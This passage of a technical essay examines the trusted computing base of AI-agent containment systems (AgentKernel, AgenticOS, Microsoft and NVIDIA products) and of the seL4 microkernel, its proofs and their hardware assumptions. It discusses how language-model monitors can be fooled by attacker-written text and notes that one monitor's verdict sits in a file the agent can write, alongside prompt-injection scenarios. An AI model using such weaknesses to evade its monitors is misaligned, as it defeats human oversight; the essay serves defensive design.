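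The paper formally lists the registry, the local service, the adapters, the cryptography and the kernel's "eBPF subsystem" as trusted. The last item should be the whole kernel, because eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel and an attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in it can switch them off. The paper excludes a compromised host kernel from its threat model, which amounts to trusting all of it. It later adds language-model classifiers to the list and acknowledges that the TCB is large and "has not been minimized".

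The paper also claims that its controls still cannot be bypassed when a developer embeds them as a library, provided the agent has no other credentials or connections. This is hard to reconcile with its criticism of Microsoft's toolkit. An embedded library shares the agent's address space, so code that takes over the process could alter the library or steal the credentials it uses.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a minimal "Ghost Kernel" that would only isolate each agent's memory, divide processor time, and produce signed evidence of what software is running. It would accept no system calls from agents. An agent would declare in advance what it needs, and a build tool would give it only the matching functions, such as one that fetches data from a named site. The agent would have no general interface for files, network connections or new processes.

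The design moves complexity into a layer called the Logic Shutter, which would interpret requests, apply policy, track where data came from and keep the log. Zhao and colleagues accept that this layer is more complex than the Ghost Kernel, and suggest splitting it into isolated parts and verifying the critical ones. A gateway would handle encrypted connections and hold passwords, so its protocol code would be part of the TCB for keeping those passwords secret. Some of the proposed functions are also broader than they look. One runs unit tests, which means executing code that the agent may have written.

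Nobody has yet built AgenticOS, so the size of the Ghost Kernel cannot be measured. The proposal still shows that a tiny kernel gives a tiny TCB only for the properties the kernel enforces alone, such as keeping agents' memory separate. A guarantee that no customer data leaves the company would also depend on the Logic Shutter and the gateway.

### Products from Microsoft and NVIDIA

Commercial systems have begun to check an agent's access outside the agent's own process. Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers as an early preview on 2 June 2026, according to Collab365's *Windows adds containment controls for local AI agents*. Developers declare which files and network resources an agent needs, and Windows enforces the limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents containment as an answer to agents' unpredictable behaviour.

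How much execution containers remove from the TCB depends on how Windows enforces them. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* reports that the Windows kernel enforces the restrictions, but also calls the isolation "hypervisor-backed". Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* mentions options for process isolation and session containment. If the kernel alone isolates the agent's process, the whole Windows kernel remains in the TCB. If the agent runs on a separate kernel above a hypervisor, a bug in that kernel does less damage. An owner would need to know which design applies before relying on the product to protect a signing key.

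NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its runtime for agents, gives each sandbox Landlock rules for files, a seccomp filter, its own view of the network and a proxy for web traffic. A supervisor program inside each sandbox launches the agent, and NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes this program as the local security boundary. The supervisor and the agent run as separate processes, so a misled agent cannot override the rules simply by changing its own memory, but this separation depends on the Linux kernel.

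NVIDIA locks the file rules when it creates a sandbox but allows changes to the network rules while the agent runs. The central gateway delivers those changes, so throughout the session it is in the TCB for the guarantee that the agent cannot contact an unlisted server. A gateway fault that develops after a sandbox starts should not loosen that sandbox's file rules.

The same kernel enforces both the container around the agent and the Landlock and seccomp rules, which NVIDIA advertises as an independent second layer of protection. An attacker with one suitable kernel exploit can therefore defeat both layers, though the second does help if someone misconfigures the container. On a Mac, this kernel belongs to the Linux virtual machine that runs the containers, and the attacker would still have to escape that machine.

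NVIDIA combines OpenShell with a component called Sentry and with enforcement in BlueField-4, a separate processor for a server's network traffic, to add a layer that does not share the host kernel. If the host cannot change the rules on that processor, they could still block a connection to an unlisted server after an attacker has taken over the host kernel. The write to the start-up file would not pass through a network processor, so the rule covering it would depend on the host kernel as much as before.

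### Classifiers inside the trusted base

Whether a path is inside a folder is an exact question, but many rules that owners want are less exact, so designers use language models as judges. *AgentKernel* has two: one checks incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other decides whether a proposed action fits the user's goal, but only in cases that fixed rules refer to it.

Such a classifier can meet one of Anderson's three requirements, since ordinary code can ensure that it runs every time. It does badly on tamper resistance because the material it judges includes text that the attacker wrote, and the attacker may be able to change its answer with the right sentence, without altering the classifier. Li and colleagues found that the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI both receive the text of the action under review. Codex CLI's monitor also receives tool output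 and the agent's own justification, and the software stores the monitor's verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

Classifiers cannot yet meet the remaining requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Developers can measure how often a classifier errs on a set of examples, but an attacker can look for examples outside that set. Even if a classifier stops 99% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

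The monitors did well in a narrower test. When Li and colleagues fed them malformed replies, errors and dropped connections, the monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The researchers argue that an attacker could trick the monitors into approving something harmful, but they did not test this.

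Designers reply that the classifier is one layer among several. In *AgentKernel*, fixed filters look for known attack phrases before the first classifier reads the text, another detector looks for attacks spread over several messages, and the kernel's list of permitted files still applies if they all fail. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but two language models that read the same email may well be misled by the same sentence, in which case the second adds little. The paper is inconsistent on this point. It states as a principle that the failure of one group of controls does not spread to the others, but later accepts that a wrong label from one can mislead the next, and that nobody has yet established how well its classifiers withstand attack.

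The reply is much stronger where the last layer is an exact rule. In *Agent libOS*, a classifier may veto an action or refer it to a person, but it cannot grant permission. If an attacker fools the classifier, the agent still has only the rights that the fixed checks allow, so the folder rule holds. *AgentKernel*'s ceiling on permissions can serve the same purpose if the owner sets it tightly enough. Neither mechanism helps with a rule against sending confidential documents, because that rule depends on the classifier.

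## How seL4 controls memory, communication and processor time

Today's agent systems add their checks on top of a conventional host kernel, which stays in the TCB. seL4 can replace that kernel. It leaves out file systems, networking and nearly all drivers, and it does not even decide which program gets which memory.

Under the minimality principle of Jochen Liedtke, who developed L4, the first kernel in seL4's family, a function belongs in a microkernel only if the system could not do its job with that function outside. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4*, two drivers remain inside the kernel. One runs the timer, which seL4 needs to interrupt a program whose time is up, and the other runs the controller that collects signals from devices. The version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors has 16,000 to 18,000 lines, more than the other versions, mainly because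 these machines need more start-up code.

The kernel provides ten types of object, and a program can use one only through a capability for it.

| Purpose | Kernel objects |
|---|---|
| Storing capabilities | CNode |
| Memory | Untyped (free memory), frame (memory for a program's data), address space |
| Communication | Endpoint (for calls), reply object (the way back from a call), notification (for signals) |
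| Execution | Thread control block (the state of a running thread), scheduling context (a right to processor time) |
| Devices | Interrupt object |

### Capability spaces

seL4 keeps capabilities in kernel memory so that programs cannot forge or alter them. Each capability occupies a slot in a table called a CNode, and the CNodes available to a program make up its capability space. In a system call, the program gives the capability's slot number and the requested operation. The kernel looks up the slot, checks the rights stored there and either performs the operation or refuses it. Even if a hostile program tries every possible number, it can reach only the objects for which its own space holds capabilities.

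In *safeL4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed such an operation on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer. It took 379 processor cycles, including 139 to switch in and out of kernel mode, 58 to find the capability, and 66 to decode it and check the rights.

### Free memory and how programs use it

After start-up, seL4 gives the capabilities for all free memory to the first user program, which acts as the system's resource manager. The kernel keeps only a fixed amount and never allocates more on its own.

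Free memory has the type Untyped and cannot be used until a program retypes it, which turns a piece of it into an object of another type. To create a thread, for example, a program has to supply Untyped memory for the thread control block. Only the kernel can read or write objects created by retyping, except for frames, which hold programs' own data.

A program can also derive further capabilities from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer, and give them to other programs. The kernel records these derivations in a capability derivation tree, according to lecture slides from the Barkhausen Institut. Copying, minting (copying with changes, such as reduced rights) and retyping all add to the tree. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel uses the tree to find and delete everything derived from it.

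An address space is a thin layer over the hardware's page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach. Placing a frame in the address space gives the program access to that memory. Two programs share memory only if a program with the necessary capabilities has placed the same frame in both address spaces.

### Calls and signals

Programs call each other through endpoints. The caller sends a short message and waits while the server does the work and replies through a reply object. Heiser calls this a protected procedure call, because it works like an ordinary function call except that the function runs in another program's address space. Messages should be no longer than a few dozen bytes. Programs exchange larger amounts of data through shared memory.

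A program with only the right to send gets no confirmation that its message arrived. The seL4 Foundation explains that a confirmation would let the receiver pass information back without permission.

A notification carries only a signal, stored as a row of bits. The badge on each sender's capability determines which bits that sender sets. The receiver reads the bits and clears them. If the same sender signals twice before the receiver reads the bits, the two signals merge, so a notification can indicate that there is work to do but not how much.

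### One subsystem from creation to revocation

Suppose a manager wants to run the mail-reading agent with 64 MiB of memory and one channel to a payment checker, the program that forwards only small payments to known accounts.

1. The manager sets aside a 64 MiB block of Untyped and keeps the capability for the whole block.
2. It retypes part of the block into a thread control block, a CNode, page tables and frames for the agent's program. It puts capabilities for the rest of the block in the agent's CNode.
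3. It creates an endpoint from its own memory, outside the block. The checker gets the right to receive calls, and the agent gets a derived capability that only allows it to make them.
4. It starts the agent's thread.

Suppose a malicious email leads the agent to run code that creates threads in an endless loop. Each new thread uses some of the block, and when the block is full, the next request fails. The block can hold at most 16,384 frames of 4 KiB each, and fewer once it also holds page tables and thread control blocks. The kernel has no reserve memory, so the loop affects only the agent. Trustworthy Systems' *Technical Information*, a page by Heiser's research group, describes a direct correspondence between the capabilities a subsystem holds and the physical memory it consumes.

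The code cannot contact a third program either, because the agent's capability space contains no endpoint, notification or shared frame that leads to one. The checker could pass such a capability to the agent, but only if the manager allowed the channel to carry capabilities. The checker could also forward the agent's messages. The TCB for keeping the agent from reaching a third program therefore includes the checker, the manager and the kernel. Capabilities do not prevent leaks through processor timing.

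To cut the agent off from payments, the manager revokes the agent's capability for the endpoint. The agent keeps running, but its next call fails. The checker can still serve other clients. To remove the agent, the manager revokes everything derived from the 64 MiB block. The kernel deletes those capabilities, destroys the thread and the other objects, and the block becomes Untyped again. This can take a while, so the kernel works in short steps and checks for pending device interrupts after each one.

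Revocation works only within the machine, so it cannot clear up the unfinished remote requests and stray access tokens that Sharma and Shah warn about.

### Budgets for processor time

The manager also has to stop the agent from using all the processor's time. seL4 always runs the highest-priority thread that is ready, so without a limit, a busy high-priority thread could keep all lower-priority threads from running. The real-time version of the kernel, which its developers have not finished verifying, requires a thread to hold a capability for a scheduling context. This object sets a budget, which is the most processor time the thread can use in each period, and the length of the period.

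Heiser gives the example of a network driver with a budget of 2 microseconds in every 10, which limits it to 20% of the processor. Suppose the same processor runs a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of work in every 100. The driver gets the higher priority so that it can respond quickly to the network. Even if it misbehaves and always uses its full budget, it takes only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. That leaves 80 for the control loop, four times what it needs, so nobody has to trust the driver for the loop to finish on time.

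An seL4 budget is only an upper limit, so other threads can use any time the driver leaves free. Older safety-critical systems often give each component a fixed time slot instead, which is wasted if the component has nothing to do.

A server can run on its caller's scheduling context. If the payment checker works this way, an agent that floods it with requests uses up its own budget of processor time.

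### Running Linux in a virtual machine

Most agents depend on software, such as command shells and large Python libraries, that was written for conventional systems. Rewriting all of it for seL4 would take a lot of work, but seL4 is also a hypervisor and can run Linux in a virtual machine.

The Linux kernel runs in the processor's guest kernel mode, with fewer privileges than seL4, and most of its instructions execute directly on the hardware. When Linux does something that must be emulated, such as using a simulated device, the processor switches to seL4, which forwards the event to a user-mode program called a virtual machine monitor. The monitor imitates the device's response and lets Linux continue.

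Each virtual machine has its own monitor. If an attacker takes over Linux and then exploits a bug in its monitor, they gain only the monitor's capabilities, which cover that one virtual machine and the channels its designer gave it. The TCB for isolation between virtual machines therefore includes seL4 but not the monitor. However, as with Firecracker, the secrecy of files inside a virtual machine depends on both its monitor and Linux.

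In a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers used this arrangement to secure the existing mission computer of an autonomous Boeing helicopter. According to Heiser, they first put the entire Linux system in one virtual machine on seL4, which gave them a working baseline but no added security. They then moved the camera software, which they trusted least, into a second virtual machine and took the network code out of Linux. Finally, they turned every critical module into a separate seL4 program, which left only the camera software running on Linux.

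Professional testers had easily broken into the original system. In the final version, they could take over the Linux virtual machine but could not get out of it. A failed break-in proves little by itself, as Anderson noted about GCOS, but the same kind of attack had succeeded before the redesign.

### LionsOS and the Microkit

A designer who uses seL4 directly has to manage every capability and page table, and even a system with five components needs hundreds of seL4 objects, possibly thousands. The Microkit, a development kit for seL4, lets the designer work with a few concepts instead. The main one is the protection domain, which combines a program with its address space, capabilities, thread and processor budget. The designer lists the protection domains, their shared memory and their channels in one file, and the Microkit's tools generate the seL4 objects from it.

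LionsOS is an operating system built on the Microkit. It has a static architecture, which means that the designer fixes the components and their permitted connections before the system starts. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, explain that each module has a single purpose and runs in its own protection domain. An incoming network packet passes through several of them:

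- The network card writes the packet to memory, and the driver puts a pointer to it in a queue. The driver has no access to the packet's contents in its own address space.
- A module called a virtualiser reads the packet's address information and works out which program should receive it.
- A copier moves the packet into memory that belongs to that program.
- The receiving program interprets the packet with its own copy of the networking library.

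This division helps to explain why the LionsOS driver mentioned earlier, which a second-year student wrote, has only 569 lines against 4,775 in Linux. On another board, the Odroid-C4, the LionsOS driver has 397 lines and the Linux driver has 10,678. These comparisons favour LionsOS because its counts exclude the virtualisers and copier, which share the network card between programs. Including those modules brings the Odroid-C4 total to 758 lines, about a fourteenth of the Linux driver's length.

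The division also means that the modules have to signal each other at the right moments, and mistakes can make the system freeze. The developers check the signalling with SPIN, a tool that searches a model of the system for such deadlocks.

Where no native driver exists, LionsOS can run a Linux driver inside a small virtual machine, where a short program connects the driver to LionsOS's queues. Writing that program typically takes a few days, and supporting a new class of device takes a few weeks in all. The same program then works for every device in that class. A virtual machine for a storage driver needs 12 MiB of memory. The driver responds more slowly than a native one, but it cannot damage the rest of the system as long as the hardware restricts which memory its device can reach.

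Heiser and colleagues built a shop payment terminal this way. Its LionsOS components include about 3,100 lines of trusted code and 66,000 lines of library code that cannot break the isolation between modules. Those totals leave out seL4 and the Linux system that drives the screen. That Linux system belongs in the TCB for the property "the customer sees the correct price", because it could display a different number. An agent system that asks its owner to approve payments on a screen would have the same problem.

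### Speed

Early microkernels were slow because splitting a system into many programs means switching between them constantly. The table shows the time taken by a call to a server in another address space on the same processor core, including the reply.

| Processor | Call (cycles) | Reply (cycles) | Total time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A53, 1.4 GHz (Raspberry Pi 3B+) | 249 | 268 | 0.37 µs | Xu and colleagues |
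| Arm Cortex-A57, 1.9 GHz (Jetson TX1) | 419 | 431 | 0.45 µs | seL4 Foundation's *Performance* |
| Intel i7-4770, 3.4 GHz | 790 | 653 | 0.42 µs | seL4 Foundation |
| RISC-V U54, 1.5 GHz (HiFive) | 744 | 751 | 1.00 µs | seL4 Foundation |

The Foundation claims that seL4 is 2 to 10 times as fast as any other microkernel. A 2019 comparison that Heiser and colleagues cite supports this. A call and reply took 986 cycles on seL4, 2,717 on a kernel now called L4Re and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. The gap between seL4 and L4Re may have narrowed since then. L4Re's *Performance Overview* lists between 613 and 1,172 cycles for a single message between address spaces on an Intel Xeon Gold 6248R, but these figures aren't directly comparable with seL4's because the processors differ.

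Xu and colleagues' experimental kernel takes only 32 cycles for a call and 12 for a reply. It runs its components in one address space and relies on the Rust language to keep them apart, which puts the Rust compiler in the TCB.

The best evidence for whole systems comes from LionsOS's developers, who measured how fast it could receive network packets and send them back. On a MaaXBoard with an Arm Cortex-A53 processor run at 1 GHz, LionsOS handled the network card's full 1 gigabit per second using about two-thirds of one core. Linux needed the whole core to handle about half that rate. On an Intel Xeon W-1250 at 3.3 GHz, LionsOS handled 10 gigabits per second on one core, while Linux handled at most 4.

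This test involves a lot of switching but very little other work. LionsOS was slower than Linux, however, at reading more than five small files from the same directory on the Odroid-C4, because it doesn't cache directory contents between reads. Xu and colleagues also found seL4 faster than Linux at running a database on the Raspberry Pi. But their seL4 set-up put the database, file system and drivers in one address space, which gave up the isolation that is the reason for using seL4.

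Speed is a weak objection to running agents on seL4, because even a microsecond per call would add little to the time an agent spends waiting for a language model before each action.

### Why few systems use it

The need for expertise is a stronger objection. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because its operations are close to the hardware. He writes that designing a good system on seL4 takes deep knowledge that few people have, and that most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of his university. Heiser and colleagues report that companies seem to have abandoned a number of seL4 projects after a few years. Other projects have succeeded. For example, the Chinese company NIO has sold electric cars with seL4 since 2024.

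Heiser considers the usability problem solved now that LionsOS and a commercial system, Kry10 OS, are available. That may be true for the embedded devices both systems target, but LionsOS does not yet aim to support cloud servers or laptops, where many agents run. Its static architecture also suits software that starts new agents on request poorly. A designer could reserve empty slots for programs to be loaded later, or let a Linux virtual machine manage its own agents, but Linux would then have to keep those agents apart.

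Genode, another framework that runs on seL4, allows components to be added and removed while the system runs, and already has many drivers for PCs. However, it also supports other microkernels and uses only the features they have in common. Heiser says that Genode therefore cannot use all of seL4's security features, and that it offers no assurance of its own correctness. Anyone who wants to run changing groups of agents on seL4 today has to choose between Genode's flexibility and the stricter structure of LionsOS, or build the missing parts themselves.

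## What the seL4 proofs establish and what they assume

When the manager revokes the agent's capability for the payment checker, the agent loses access only if the kernel deletes everything derived from that capability. For most kernels, the evidence that they do this comes from testing, but for seL4 it comes from a mathematical proof checked by computer. The proof covers the kernel's C code in certain configurations and rests on assumptions, some of which have turned out to be false on real machines.

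### Refinement

The proof relates two descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines in formal logic what each system call does. The other description is the C code, which a tool translates into the same logic. Both describe a machine that moves from state to state, and a behaviour is a sequence of such moves as seen from outside the kernel. The theorem, called functional correctness, is

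behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(abstract specification)

The C code can do only what the specification allows. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks.

There are far too many behaviours to check one at a time. The verifiers instead defined a relation R, which holds between an abstract state a and a C state c when both represent the same situation. They then proved two facts:

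1. Every starting state of the C code is related to a starting state of the specification.
2. If R(a, c) holds and the C code can move from c to c′, the specification can make a matching move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

It follows by induction that the specification can match the C code however long the kernel runs. Logicians call this relationship refinement.

Revocation shows what proving the second fact involves. In the specification, the capability derivation tree is a mathematical tree in which a derived capability has a parent. The C code stores the same information as a linked list, in which each entry contains the addresses of its neighbours. R requires the list to encode the tree. When the C code deletes a capability, it must link the neighbours on either side to each other. If a programmer had mixed up two of those addresses, the list would no longer match the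 tree, and the proof would fail at that point.

The team finished this proof on 29 July 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", the word that marks a step assumed without proof. The project still celebrates the date each year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

An implementation can correctly follow a specification that lets every program read all memory. The verifiers therefore proved three security theorems about seL4's specification and used refinement to extend them to the code.

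Integrity means that a program can change only what the system's policy allows, whatever system calls it makes. The capabilities in the system determine this policy, which lists who may write to what. The mail-reading agent therefore cannot alter the signing process's memory if the agent has no capability that leads there. The integrity theorem does not stop the payment checker from writing a wrong amount where it is allowed to write.

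Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn data without permission. Suppose the machine runs twice, from starting states that differ only in the signing key. If the policy allows no information to flow from the signer to the agent, the agent must observe the same things in both runs. The policy can also let information pass from one program to another only through a third, such as a filter. This version of the property is called intransitive noninterference.

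Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality. If the specification allows either of two results, the code could pick one according to a secret bit and still comply. The seL4 team had to remove such choices from the specification before they could extend the confidentiality theorem to the code.

The theorem also applies only between security domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor under a fixed schedule, and not between any two threads. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the team then worked, the original version required designers to switch off direct memory access by devices and the delivery of device interrupts. If the agent may send requests to the signer and receive replies, the policy allows information to flow between them, so the secrecy of the key depends on what the signer puts in its replies.

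Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows from the rule that programs must supply whatever memory the kernel uses on their behalf. Availability in this sense does not make services reliable. If a file server crashes, its clients lose access to their files even though the kernel is working correctly.

### From C to machine code

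A processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the C code. Heiser writes that the team uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. GCC might also give an ambiguous piece of C a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

The seL4 team uses translation validation, which checks the compiler's output instead of the compiler. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* describes tools that convert the C code and the machine code into a common intermediate language representing the program's control flow. SMT solvers, which search for a case in which a logical formula fails, then prove that the two versions are equivalent, one short sequence of code at a time. The search space grows exponentially with the number of bits the processor handles at once, which made moving from 32-bit to 64-bit processors hard.

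Where this proof exists, the compiler is no longer in the TCB for the kernel's correctness, but several other tools take its place. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that two of them, the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, do not provide the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that checks the main proofs. The proof also covers only the kernel, so programs running on it still depend on the compiler. For example, seL4 version 16 includes a fix for a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated a function that programs call to give up the processor (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026).

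Under the usual definition, a verified kernel is still part of the TCB, because its failure would break every property that depends on it. Heiser's stronger claim, that verification removes the kernel from the TCB, is therefore not true under that definition. The proof makes the kernel trustworthy, and the remaining doubt is about whether the proof's assumptions hold.

### Worst-case execution time

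Designers of control systems also need to know the longest time the kernel can take to respond to an interrupt. To find it, analysts divide the kernel's machine code into blocks, work out the longest time each block can take and how many times each loop can repeat, and then find the slowest possible path. No kernel operation can take longer than this path if the timing figures for the processor are right.

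The team first analysed seL4's worst-case execution time (WCET) on ARM11 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. Heiser reports that the analysis went stale because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and that the team has recently redone it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes a kernel with 154 functions, about 3,200 blocks and 50 loops. Existing tools had to change because they were built for applications that end by returning from their main function, whereas a kernel operation ends by switching to user mode.

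The limit applies to the kernel only. It does not show that the payment checker will answer in time.

### A correct kernel with the wrong layout

Suppose the manager's programmer wants to avoid copying messages, and so also maps a frame of the signer's memory into the agent's address space. The frame happens to contain the signing key. seL4 would set up the mapping as requested, and the agent could read the key. The theorems would still hold, because the capabilities would now define a policy that lets information flow from the signer to the agent.

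Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 may not be verified, because many configurations are not, and that even a verified kernel does not guarantee that the system on top of it isolates anything.

A designer can reduce the risk with capDL, a language for describing which program should hold which capabilities. On one 32-bit Arm configuration, the team has proved that a start-up program creates exactly the layout in the description. This rules out mistakes in setting up the layout, but if the description gives the agent access to the key, the start-up program will grant that access.

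### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation publishes the assumptions. The right-hand column gives an example of what could happen if each one is false.

| Assumption | What it concerns | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel | One thread could receive values left behind by another |
| The kernel manages caches and the TLB correctly | Fast copies of memory and of page-table entries | A program could keep access to memory that the kernel has taken away |
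| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | The kernel could start by handing its own memory to a program |
| The kernel's own memory behaves as the model predicts | Conditions that people, not the proof assistant, checked for completeness | The kernel could read or write the wrong place |
| The hardware works | Processor and memory chips | Any guarantee could fail |
| Only the processor accesses memory | Network cards, disks and other devices | A device could overwrite the kernel |
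| The model includes every way for information to travel | Timing, above all | Secrets could leak, though integrity would hold |

Some of these failures have happened. The July 2026 release fixed a bug in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors that could crash the whole machine. The bug was present in every earlier version. It affected verified configurations too, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct. A program could trigger it only if it had the right to change its own memory mappings. Components built with the Microkit do not have that right, but a component with Untyped memory could give it to itself. The agent in the earlier example, which has its own 64 MiB block, could therefore have crashed a machine with such a processor.

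The same release fixed a fault in thread switching on Arm that could mix up the value of one register. The proofs for verified configurations also assume that this code is correct. seL4's developers rated the severity of this fault as medium and that of the crash as critical.

The seL4 Foundation, which promotes the kernel, says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, about 10,000 lines, since 2009. It also says that people have found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel over the same period. The Foundation has an interest in seL4's reputation, but it has published the unfavourable results too, and the contrast is what one would expect if the proof works. It also suggests that an attacker would look for defects in the unverified code. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanks Anthropic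 for reporting a number of the issues.

### Devices that write to memory

A network card writes each incoming packet directly to a memory address supplied by its driver, without going through the processor. This is called direct memory access (DMA). The processor's page tables do not restrict these writes, so a faulty or hostile driver could supply the address of the kernel's own code, and the card would overwrite it.

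The remedy is an IOMMU (Arm calls it a System MMU), a hardware unit that checks each address a device uses against a table of permitted memory. With the right table, the card can write only to the packet buffers, so a compromised driver can corrupt packets but cannot use the card to overwrite the kernel.

seL4 can use such units, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes them into account. A designer without an IOMMU has to trust or verify every driver for a DMA device, and the TCB for all of the machine's properties then includes those drivers. A designer who uses one has to trust the hardware and the unverified code that sets it up. The second choice is usually better for a system with many drivers, because one mechanism restricts them all. Either way, a machine that runs agents needs a network card and so falls partly outside the proof.

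### Rowhammer

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program doesn't need permission to access the neighbouring rows, because it only reads or writes its own memory.

If the neighbouring row contains a page table, a flipped bit could map someone else's memory into the attacker's address space. The kernel would have worked correctly, since every check would have given the right answer before the hardware changed the data. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if someone can make hardware misbehave, whether by Rowhammer, radiation or running it too fast. An agent that can write and run its own code could try Rowhammer, so the choice of memory chips matters even with a verified kernel.

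### Timing channels and time protection

A processor's instruction set specification defines what each instruction does but deliberately omits how long it takes, so even a perfect proof against it cannot cover timing. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes proofs of security properties of the CHERI instruction set itself, but those proofs do not make the processor's timing uniform.

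A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose the agent fills the cache with its own data, and the signer then runs and pushes some of that data out. When the agent runs again, it measures which of its reads have become slow and learns which parts of the cache the signer used. If the parts used depend on the key, the agent learns something about it. No capability check takes place, because the agent has only read its own memory.

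Heiser's group calls its defence time protection. The kernel has to remove the effects that one security domain could leave behind for another:

- For a large cache that domains share, the kernel gives each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache.
- For small caches and other state inside a processor core, it resets everything when it switches domains.
- It makes every switch take the same time, because the length of a reset can itself reveal what the previous domain did.

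The second measure requires hardware support. Sison (2026) recounts tests by his colleague Ge, who found that the x86 and Arm processors she examined had no way to reset many parts of a core's internal state. Some of these parts could not be switched off either, so certain channels were impossible to close. On x86, software could not clear the smallest cache without clearing all the larger ones, which is slow.

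RISC-V offers a way round this because anyone can modify an open processor design. With ETH Zurich, the group added what was missing to Ariane, a RISC-V core, and microkerneldude reports that a small change was highly effective. The proofs are not finished, and in June 2026 Sison's *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* still described obstacles to verifying the mechanism.

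The confidentiality theorem does not currently protect a signing key from an agent that shares a processor with the signer and can measure time precisely. Cryptographic code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key removes much of this risk, but the key's secrecy then depends on that code.

### What is proved on which processor

The table shows the status of the seL4 proofs in late 2026. The fast path is shortcut code for the most common calls between programs, and "real-time" refers to the version of seL4 with scheduling contexts and budgets.

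| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C | Verified system start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Arm 64-bit, hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Begun |
| RISC-V 64-bit | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
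| RISC-V 64-bit, real-time | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Arm, real-time | In progress | No | No | No | No |
| x86 64-bit | Yes, without fast path | No | No | No | No |
| Several cores | In progress | No | No | No | No |

The two dated results come from Proofcraft (2026), whose founders led the seL4 verification. Writing in March, Heiser still expected the real-time result in 2027, but it arrived early. Sources disagree about one cell, the machine-code proof for 64-bit RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports this proof, but the Foundation's list of verified configurations mentions a machine-code proof only for 32-bit Arm.

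For agents that need Linux in a virtual machine, the 64-bit Arm version now fits best because it combines hypervisor support with the security theorems. But it still relies on the compiler being correct, and its version with processor budgets is unverified. The x86 version, which suits most rented servers, offers much weaker assurance. Its proof does not cover virtual machines, and the July 2026 release fixed a critical flaw that let a hostile virtual machine, working with its own hostile monitor, run code in kernel mode. The earlier argument that a compromised monitor endangers only its own virtual machine was therefore wrong for some x86 configurations for three releases.

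The proofs also cover only a single core, where a system call can be treated largely as one uninterrupted step. If two cores run kernel code at once, each may change data while the other is using it. The team plans to verify a multikernel, in which every core runs its own copy of seL4 and each copy works only on its own data. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules this for the third quarter of 2028.

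### Other verified kernels

seL4 still lacks a proof for a kernel that several cores can run at the same time, but CertiKOS, from Yale University, has one. SeKVM, from Columbia University, is based on Linux's KVM, and its developers moved the functions that protect virtual machines into a small verified core and treated the rest of Linux as untrusted. This keeps Linux's drivers available and suits cloud servers better than a new operating system would.

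Atmosphere is a newer microkernel written in Rust and verified with Verus, a tool that uses an SMT solver for most of the proof work. This saves a lot of labour, but anyone who relies on the proofs has to trust Verus and the solver, which are much larger than the core of a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL.

Heiser, a competitor, claims that all other verified kernels use access lists and are therefore open to confused-deputy attacks. This weakness would matter less for a hypervisor that only keeps virtual machines apart than for a system in which many small programs call each other. seL4 may also be used in the cloud, since the company Neutrality is building a hosting platform on it.

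### What a proof costs

The first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It has 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 for each line of code. The seL4 proofs now total more than a million lines.

Heiser reports that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If code length is a fair stand-in for that size, a proof for all 40 million lines of Linux would take about 240 million person-years by this rule. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the verified part has to be small.

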